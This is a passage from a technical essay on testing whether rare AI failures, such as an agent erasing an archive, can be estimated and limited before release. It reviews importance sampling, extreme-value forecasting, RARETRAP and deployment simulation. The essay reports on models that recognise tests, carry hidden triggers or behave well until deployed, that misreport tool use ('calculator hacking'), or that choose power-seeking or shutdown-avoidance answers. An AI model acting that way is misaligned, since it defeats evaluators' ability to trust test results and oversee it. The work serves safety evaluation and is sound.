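The weight λ can be small. Y scores better than X once λ exceeds about 0.4%, because their worst groups differ so much. Y also scores better than the leveled-down Model Z under the blend, since Y has the lower average. Lahoti and colleagues' adversarial method already uses such a blend.

However, a blend does not guarantee any particular worst-group loss, and how well it works can depend on the model. Holland and Hamada examined SharpDRO, an image-classification method that in practice combines average loss with extra weight on the worst-performing levels of image corruption. SharpDRO had worked well on large networks that can fit every training image, but its accuracy across corruption levels fell sharply on a small network, which could not fit the difficult images without doing worse on the easy ones.

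A cap makes the worst case a constraint, so the developer minimizes average loss only among models whose worst-group loss or CVaR is below a chosen limit. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's requirements work this way, as does Chittepu and colleagues' limit on harm. Once a model meets the cap, all further effort goes into average performance, and the developer gives up any further improvement in the worst case. If no available model can meet the cap, the problem has no solution, which would at least be a clear signal not to deploy the agent in the worst group.

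The remaining option leaves training alone and applies caution when the model responds. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, generate several candidate responses and collect ratings for each, from people or from a reward model applied to reworded versions. They then calculate a cautious value for each response:

V = −(1/β) × log( mean of e^(−β × rating) )

When β is close to zero, V is close to the average rating, and as β grows, V approaches the lowest rating. Suppose three people rate one response 9, 9 and 3, and all three rate another 6.5. The first has the higher average, 7 against 6.5. At β = 0.1 its V is 6.58, so it still ranks higher, but at β = 1 its V is 4.09 and the second response ranks higher. A developer can also limit the gap between the average and V, which rules out responses that divide people too sharply.

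Human raters gave the most successful version an average score of 8.08, compared with 7.56 for choosing the response with the highest average rating. The mean score on the worst 10% of prompts rose from 6.73 to 7.62. But under automated scoring, the average reward fell slightly. The gain in human scores was about 0.1 on prompts where raters agreed and 1.0 where they disagreed most. Estimating disagreement added at most about 3% to response time.

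This method can only choose among the responses the model proposes. If none satisfies the cap, the algorithm falls back to the full set of candidates, whereas an agent about to delete something should stop and ask. The method also relies on disagreement among raters as the sign of risk, so if every rater approves a deletion because nobody knows that the backup is missing, it won't detect the risk.

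### Measuring the right degree of pessimism

The right cap depends on how much routine loss increases for each further high-permission failure avoided. For example, the agent with only routine and high-permission sessions has a routine loss of 0.01 + 0.04θ² and a high-permission loss of 0.01 + 0.49(1 − θ)². The table is for a million sessions a day, 100 of them high-permission. Its last column compares each cap with the one above it.

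| Cap on high-permission failure rate | Routine failure rate | Added routine failures per high-permission failure avoided |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3% | |
| 5% | 3.0% | 1,470 |
| 2% | 3.9% | 2,990 |
| 1.1% | 4.6% | 7,870 |

If customers consider an erased archive 2,000 times as bad as a botched calendar entry, total harm is lowest with a cap of about 5%. Group DRO would set the cap at 3.4%, where the two failure rates are equal. That would be the best choice if an erased archive were about 2,900 times as bad, but this figure depends only on where the two curves cross and how common each kind of session is, not on how bad customers consider the loss of an archive.

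A developer could draw up such a table for a real agent by training models at several caps and testing them on the same sessions. About 590 high-permission test sessions per model would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 5% and a 2% failure rate at the usual 5% significance level. The tests should include legitimate deletions, so that needless refusals count as failures. The developer would also have to ask customers how many routine failures they would accept to avoid one erased archive, and have several people relabel a sample of the data to estimate how many labels are wrong.

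Future traffic is harder to measure. If high-permission sessions became ten times as common, the best cap would fall from about 5% to 1.1%. Choosing 1.1% now would add the equivalent of about 8,000 routine failures a day if traffic stayed the same, while keeping 5% would add about 62,000 a day if the growth happened. The stricter cap is therefore better if the chance of such growth is above about 12%. The developer only needs to judge whether the chance is above or below that threshold, which doesn't take a precise forecast.

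## Whether rare failures can be measured before deployment

A cap on a failure rate is useful only if the developer can check before release that the model stays below it. The simplest check is to run the model many times and count failures, but this takes a very large number of runs when failures are rare.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails with probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn) when p is small. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

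e^(−pn) = 0.05, so p = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

If a system's failure rate were above 3/n, it would have less than a 5% chance of getting through n trials without a failure. So 300 trials without a failure show with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 1%, and showing that it is at most one in a million takes about three million. The bound rises to about 4.7/n if one trial fails and 6.3/n if two do. A developer who fixes a failure and tests again needs new trials, because the fix was designed around the old ones.

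To pass such a test reliably, a model must have a failure rate well below the bound. A model with a true failure rate of one in a million has only a 5% chance of completing three million trials without a failure. For an 80% chance, its true rate would have to be about one in 13 million.

Developers need far fewer test sessions if they know which group is dangerous. High-permission sessions make up one in 10,000 of the hypothetical agent's traffic. A developer who can produce these sessions on demand needs 300 without a failure to bound their failure rate at 1%. A developer who doesn't know the group must use the p/α bound, which requires showing that the overall failure rate is below one in a million. That takes three million sessions without a failure.

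These figures assume a perfect judge and trials drawn from the same distribution as the sessions after release. If the judge detects only half of all failures, the bound doubles to 6/n.

### Testing dangerous inputs more often

Importance sampling reduces the number of trials by testing suspicious inputs more often than they occur and then correcting for the excess. If input x has probability p(x) in deployment and q(x) in the test, then

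P(failure) = average over test inputs of [ p(x)/q(x) × fail(x) ]

where fail(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose half of a 1,000-session test consists of high-permission sessions. The test has made these sessions 5,000 times too common, so each failure in them counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. Model Y fails in 1% of them, or about five of the 500. The estimate is 5 × (1/5,000) / 1,000, or one in a million, which is Y's true catastrophe rate. A direct sample of 1,000 sessions would almost certainly have contained no catastrophes at all.

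The method is unreliable when some failures occur in sessions the test rarely samples. Suppose routine sessions also end in catastrophe once in a million times, which doubles the true rate. The 500 routine sessions in the test will almost certainly include no such failure, so the estimate stays near one in a million. If one of them did fail, it would have a weight of about 2 and raise the estimate to 0.002, a thousand times too high. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage and notes that the estimate can collapse even when the test produces many failures.

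### Estimates checked against billions of runs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested four estimators on a problem small enough for them to check the answers. They used language models with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random text, such as strings of English words or pieces of Python code. A "failure" meant that the model ranked a particular token as the most likely to come next. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs of each kind to find the true probabilities, then selected tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimator was limited to about 65,000 runs, too few for direct sampling to produce most of these events even once.

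Two of the estimators use importance sampling:

- Independent token gradient importance sampling calculates how much each possible token at each position tends to raise the target's score. It makes the helpful tokens more common, samples new inputs, and repeats the calculation.
- Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling takes a random walk through complete inputs. It replaces one token at a time and accepts or rejects each change so that the walk spends more time on inputs with a high target score. This can find combinations of tokens that matter only together.

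The other two use activation extrapolation, which doesn't need to find a failing input. It runs the model on ordinary random inputs, records numbers from inside the model, and estimates how often those numbers would reach the values that cause the failure:

- Quadratic logit decomposition splits each recorded activation into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. It can then pair the first part from any input with the second part from any other, which turns 65,000 real activations into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token.
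- Gaussian logit difference fits a bell-shaped curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, and estimates the chance that the gap closes.

For a true probability p and an estimate q, the error score is p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. It is zero for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for one that is ten times too high and 6.7 for one that is ten times too low. The table gives average scores over the eight kinds of text. The first row uses the best single guess for all tokens as a stand-in for direct sampling.

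| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian logit difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Independent token gradient | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Metropolis–Hastings | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best at every model size. The random-walk version overtook the simpler one in the larger models, probably because interactions between tokens mattered more there. Quadratic logit decomposition improved with many more samples but leveled off at a worse score than importance sampling, which suggests that its main weakness is its assumption of independence. For example, if a failure requires two internal signals, each present for one input in a thousand, the failure rate is one in a million when the signals are independent but one in a thousand when they always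 occur together.

Wu and Hilton still consider activation extrapolation promising because importance sampling can't work when finding failing inputs is infeasible. They give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen hash, but it is easy to estimate the probability of that hash by treating the output as random. A search would also fail for a model that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048.

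The experiment differs greatly from the case of an agent that erases an archive. Its input tokens were independent of one another, unlike those in real text, and a developer could block a single output token that worried them. The failures that matter usually involve long responses or a series of actions.

### A second look at the same benchmark

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that the importance-sampling methods often missed every failing input for the rarest tokens and returned an estimate of zero. The scoring had hidden this serious problem. The original error score is infinite when an estimate is zero, so Wu and Hilton had first adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer testing a new model wouldn't know.

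Their replacement score stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. They also introduced a new estimator, which moves a set of activations toward the failure in stages and multiplies the probabilities of passing each stage. When both kinds of error were penalized about equally, the new estimator did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, quadratic logit decomposition did better because it tends to overestimate.

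The second scoring is usually more relevant to a release decision, because an underestimate can put a dangerous model into use, while an overestimate only delays a safe one. But an estimator that is always too high could block every model, so developers would need to know roughly how large its bias is.

Even the reference probabilities are uncertain for the rarest events. An event with a probability of one in a billion occurs about four times in 4.3 billion runs, which gives a relative standard error of about 48%. Parulekar and Liu also warn that their estimates aren't certified bounds. Their estimator assumes a particular shape for the distribution of activations, and some of the activations it includes may not correspond to any possible text.

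### Rare responses to a single request

The small-model experiments varied the input and always took the model's top choice. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) instead held the request fixed and estimated how often the model's randomly sampled responses would be harmful. Testing only one response per request can make a model look much safer than it is. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most likely next token, but 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer when 10,000 responses were sampled for each.

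Their method applies importance sampling to responses:

1. Calculate the average difference between the model's activations on unsafe and safe examples. Adding this difference to the activations during use creates a version of the model that gives harmful answers more often.
2. Keep the altered model close to the original, either by mixing the two models' token probabilities or by switching back to the original after the first few tokens.
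3. Sample responses from the altered model and have a judge mark the harmful ones.
4. Weight each harmful response by how much less likely it is under the original model, and average the results.

The estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate a harmful response rate of about one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 direct samples would have had a 95% chance of containing no harmful response.

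A low rate of harmful answers to one wording of a request gives little assurance about other wordings. The researchers had a language model rephrase the requests without trying to defeat the safety training. For Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated chance of a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about one in eight million, but one rephrasing raised it to 28%. The first figure is doubtful because the researchers checked their estimates against only 10,000 direct samples per request, too few to confirm a rate that low. Even so, the jump is so large that an estimate for one wording can't represent the risk from users who ask the same thing in different ways.

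The method also requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators of commercial models often lack. The experiments covered only single responses from models that don't reason before answering. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model instead of creating a second one. They repeatedly shift effort toward partial responses that seem more likely to end in the rare event, using the model's internal representations as a guide.

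### Forecasting from the worst requests in a test

A developer also has to know how a model will respond to requests that nobody has tested. Jones and colleagues forecast this from elicitation probabilities, the chance that each test request produces a given behavior. In a large deployment, much of the risk comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities, so the researchers predict how high those probabilities will get as the number of requests grows.

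The forecast uses a result from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For each test request with elicitation probability p, the researchers calculate a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

For a wide class of distributions, each tenfold increase in the number of requests eventually raises the highest expected score by the same amount. The researchers fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of requests in deployment. They call this the Gumbel-tail method, after the distribution they assume the largest scores follow.

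Suppose the fitted line gives a highest elicitation probability of one in 10,000 among 100 requests and one in 1,000 among 1,000 requests. The natural logarithm of that probability goes from −9.21 to −6.91, which multiplies it by 0.75. Each further tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies it by 0.75 again, so the forecast is about 0.6% for the worst of 10,000 requests and 2.1% for the worst of 100,000. A developer who saw nothing above one in 1,000 in the test would expect a few requests after release to elicit the behavior about once in every 50 attempts.

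The main test used requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts for 90,000 requests based on 900 were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all combinations of test and deployment size, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the average error was about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. The method forecast too low a value in 34% of cases. A simpler method, which fitted a bell-shaped curve to all the scores instead of using only the highest, was too low in 72% of cases.

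A one-in-three chance of underestimating the risk is high for a release test, so the developer would have to add a safety margin. The ten highest scores also vary from one test set to the next. In most of these experiments, the researchers measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence because a program can compute it directly. The forecasts were closer when they sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. The average error was then about a factor of 1.5, but that test covered no more than 10,000 requests.

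They also used the method to forecast misaligned choices, varying the instructions that set a model's role. On multiple-choice questions about whether the model would seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere, the forecast of the highest probability of a misaligned answer was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler forecast. Choosing an answer is much easier to measure than taking an action, so this is only weak evidence about agents.

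All these forecasts assume that the test requests come from the same distribution as the later ones, and that risk rises smoothly toward the extreme. A hidden trigger would violate the second assumption. If a model behaves perfectly until a request contains one particular phrase, evaluators can't predict the jump in risk from the ten highest scores on requests without that phrase.

### Working up through levels of severity

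*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* presents RARETRAP, which estimates the probability of a severe behavior by passing through milder versions of it. The method only needs to send prompts and read the responses. One of its tests measures over-generation, in which a model produces an extremely long response and wastes computing resources. The estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort shows how the procedure works:

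1. Generate 1,000 random prompts and measure the length of each response. The longest tenth exceeded 878 tokens.
2. Keep the prompts for that tenth and make small random changes to them, accepting only changes that keep the response above 878 tokens. This produces a new set of 1,000, of which the longest tenth exceeded 1,719 tokens.
3. Repeat from the new threshold. The next one was 8,118 tokens.
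4. Stop when at least a tenth of a set reaches the target of 20,000 tokens. In the last set, 33.5% did.

The estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about one in 3,000. The procedure took 3,700 prompts, and the same number of independent prompts would have produced only about one response of that length. In four cases where the researchers also sampled directly, the average of five RARETRAP runs fell within the direct sample's 95% confidence interval. The researchers make no claim about accuracy at much lower probabilities.

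RARETRAP estimates probabilities over randomly generated prompts rather than ones from users. It draws 200 random numbers and converts them into 40 tokens using the token embeddings of a second model, the surrogate. With the same surrogate for each model, the estimated probability of over-generation ranged from 0.4% for Qwen3-14B to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning. For NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-9B, it was 54.5% with the model as its own surrogate and 0.9% with Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate. The figures can therefore be used to compare models on a common set of prompts, but they aren't estimates of how often over-generation occurs in deployment.

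The method needs a failure that varies by degree. Response length increases gradually, so a somewhat long response indicates where to look for a longer one. An agent either deletes the only copy of a file or doesn't, so the method can't approach a deletion gradually unless the developer finds an intermediate measure. The number of safety checks the agent skips might work, but only if skipping more of them leads toward the deletion.

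### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI tests new models on conversations people have already had with older ones. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes the procedure. The researchers remove the old model's last response, have the new model write a replacement, and use an automated grader to count misbehavior. They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series and compared the predicted rates of misbehavior with the rates measured after release.

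OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares simulated deployment with the company's existing tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts. In the 13 directly comparable cases where a behavior's frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 (92%) and the existing tests did so in seven (54%). The simulation's median prediction was off by a factor of 1.5.

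Assuming that nothing would change was a stronger baseline. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat that baseline in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. Developers most need to know about the categories that changed by at least a factor of 1.5, and the simulation had the smaller error in eight of those 11.

The simulation's largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses from GPT-5.4, but the true rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A developer who relied on this prediction and set a release limit of 10 per 100,000 would have approved a model with 3.5 times the allowed rate. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. They estimate that the largest error would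 have been about a factor of 2.5 if the environments had matched perfectly.

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. At a million messages a day, a failure just below that limit would occur about five times daily. For new kinds of misalignment, the researchers set a higher threshold in advance, about one in 33,000. The chat data excluded enterprise customers, API traffic and OpenAI's coding agent, so it may have contained few situations like the agent's high-permission sessions.

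A separate experiment used about 120,000 recorded tasks from coding agents inside OpenAI. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict, so another language model imitated the tools' responses. The imitation became hard to detect when that model had access to the original code and past tool results. A model asked to pick the real record from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% without the added information. Realistic tool responses can still misrepresent the consequences of an action. For example, if the imitation supplies a backup that didn't exist, the test will record a catastrophic deletion as harmless.

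The researchers suggest extending the method by replaying more of the conversations likely to produce misalignment and correcting the estimate for the oversampling. This would be importance sampling on real traffic, and it would have the same trouble measuring failures in conversations that seemed safe.

### Whether the model recognizes the test

Trials without failures are poor evidence if the model behaves well because it suspects a test. Williams and colleagues measured this evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each record came from a test, and they searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was being evaluated for alignment and, separately, for any discussion of oversight. The table gives the percentage of records in each category. The range for traditional tests shows the lowest and highest rates among groups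 of tests, and the second row covers only alignment tests.

| Measure | Real conversations | Simulated deployment | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy identified a test | 5.38 | 5.12 | 98.9–100 |
| Reasoning mentioned an alignment test | 0.018 | 0.007 | 1.2–26.8 |
| Reasoning discussed oversight | 0.12 | 0.076 | 0.84–76.0 |

The simulated conversations looked almost the same as real ones on these measures, while the traditional tests were easy to spot, often from features such as exam-style questions. Replaying real conversations therefore removes much of the reason to distrust a test that finds no failures. But the figures are averages over ordinary traffic, so a model that detected only simulated high-permission sessions would barely change them. A model might also detect a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

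### What each method assumes about the inputs

The methods estimate different quantities, so a low figure from one doesn't confirm a low figure from another.

| Method | What varies | Assumed inputs | Rarest case studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-model estimators | Input | Independent random tokens with known probabilities | 1 in a billion |
| Sampling from an altered model | Response | One fixed request | About 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples |
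| Extreme-value forecast | Request and response | Later requests resemble the test requests | Worst of 90,000 requests in the main test |
| RARETRAP | Prompt | Random prompts built with a surrogate model | About 2 in 10,000 |
| Deployment simulation | Conversation and response | New conversations resemble recent ones | About 1 in 200,000 messages |

The small-model estimators estimated the lowest probabilities, but on the least realistic inputs. Deployment simulation, which used the most realistic inputs, can't estimate probabilities nearly as low. Nobody has yet estimated such low probabilities on such realistic inputs for a large model that acts as an agent.

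None of these methods can bound failures in a condition that its input distribution leaves out. Suppose the distribution used for testing gives a failure rate of p, but after release a fraction ε of sessions belong to a new condition in which the model fails with probability f. The failure rate in deployment is then

(1 − ε) × p + ε × f

Two models can behave identically on every input in the test distribution even if one never fails under a condition missing from it and the other always does. An estimate based only on behavior under the test distribution therefore can't limit the failure rate under the missing condition. Even if the failure rate on the test distribution is one in a billion, a new condition that makes up one session in 10,000 could cause 100 failures a day among a million daily sessions. The missing condition might be a new tool, a new kind of attack or one of the unlisted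 beliefs that Anthropic found after its cybersecurity incidents.

One response is to test on a distribution so wide that every possible input has some probability. Wu and Hilton suggest this for detecting a model that behaves well only until it concludes that it has been deployed. The p/α bound then limits the failure rate under every condition, where α is the condition's share of the wide distribution. But α may be tiny. If it is one in a trillion, limiting the condition's failure rate to 1% would require an overall rate below one in 100 trillion. Confirming that by direct sampling would take about 300 trillion trials without a failure, and nobody has shown that an estimator is accurate at such low rates. The definition of catastrophe would also have to be strict enough that a safe model would never meet it by accident, because even a few harmless outputs counted as catastrophes could far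 outnumber the real ones.

### Training on an estimate

If an estimate can detect a failure that hasn't happened yet, a developer could also train the model to lower that estimate. Wu and Hilton argue that this generalizes adversarial training. When the estimate comes from importance sampling, lowering it is essentially adversarial training, because importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the failure. Activation extrapolation doesn't find such inputs, so training against its estimates would be a new method. If the estimate changes smoothly with the model's parameters, the developer can calculate which small changes would reduce it.

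In principle, this could reduce failures that no adversary can trigger, which is the aim of relaxed adversarial training. But the estimate has to stay accurate while training lowers it. If the failure requires two internal signals, and each occurs independently on one input in a thousand, the true rate and the estimate are both one in a million. Training could make each signal ten times rarer but cause the two to always occur together. The estimate would then fall to one in 100 million, while the true rate would rise to one in 10,000.

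*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), a theoretical paper from the Alignment Research Center, derives estimates for a simple kind of neural network from its structure instead of from samples. This method is substantially more efficient than sampling, and the paper suggests that further work could make training much more efficient when rare events dominate the loss. The result covers untrained networks with random parameters, so it is not yet a method for language models.

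The other estimates fit more naturally into testing. A developer could train on RARETRAP's prompts and then measure the same behavior again. A developer could also use the highest elicitation probabilities to choose requests for further training, but Jones and colleagues also propose tracking these probabilities after release to warn that a deployment is close to a failure. OpenAI has already used deployment simulation to inform mitigations and release decisions.

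For now, the evidence supports using these estimates as release tests, within the range of inputs and probabilities where researchers have checked them. No experiment described here trained a model to minimize its estimated failure probability and then confirmed that the true probability had fallen. The small language models would be a good place to try this, since researchers could measure the true rate afterward by running billions of new inputs. A developer who trained a larger model this way would need a separate release test, with a different estimator and conversations not used in training, because training can lower one estimate without making the model safer.
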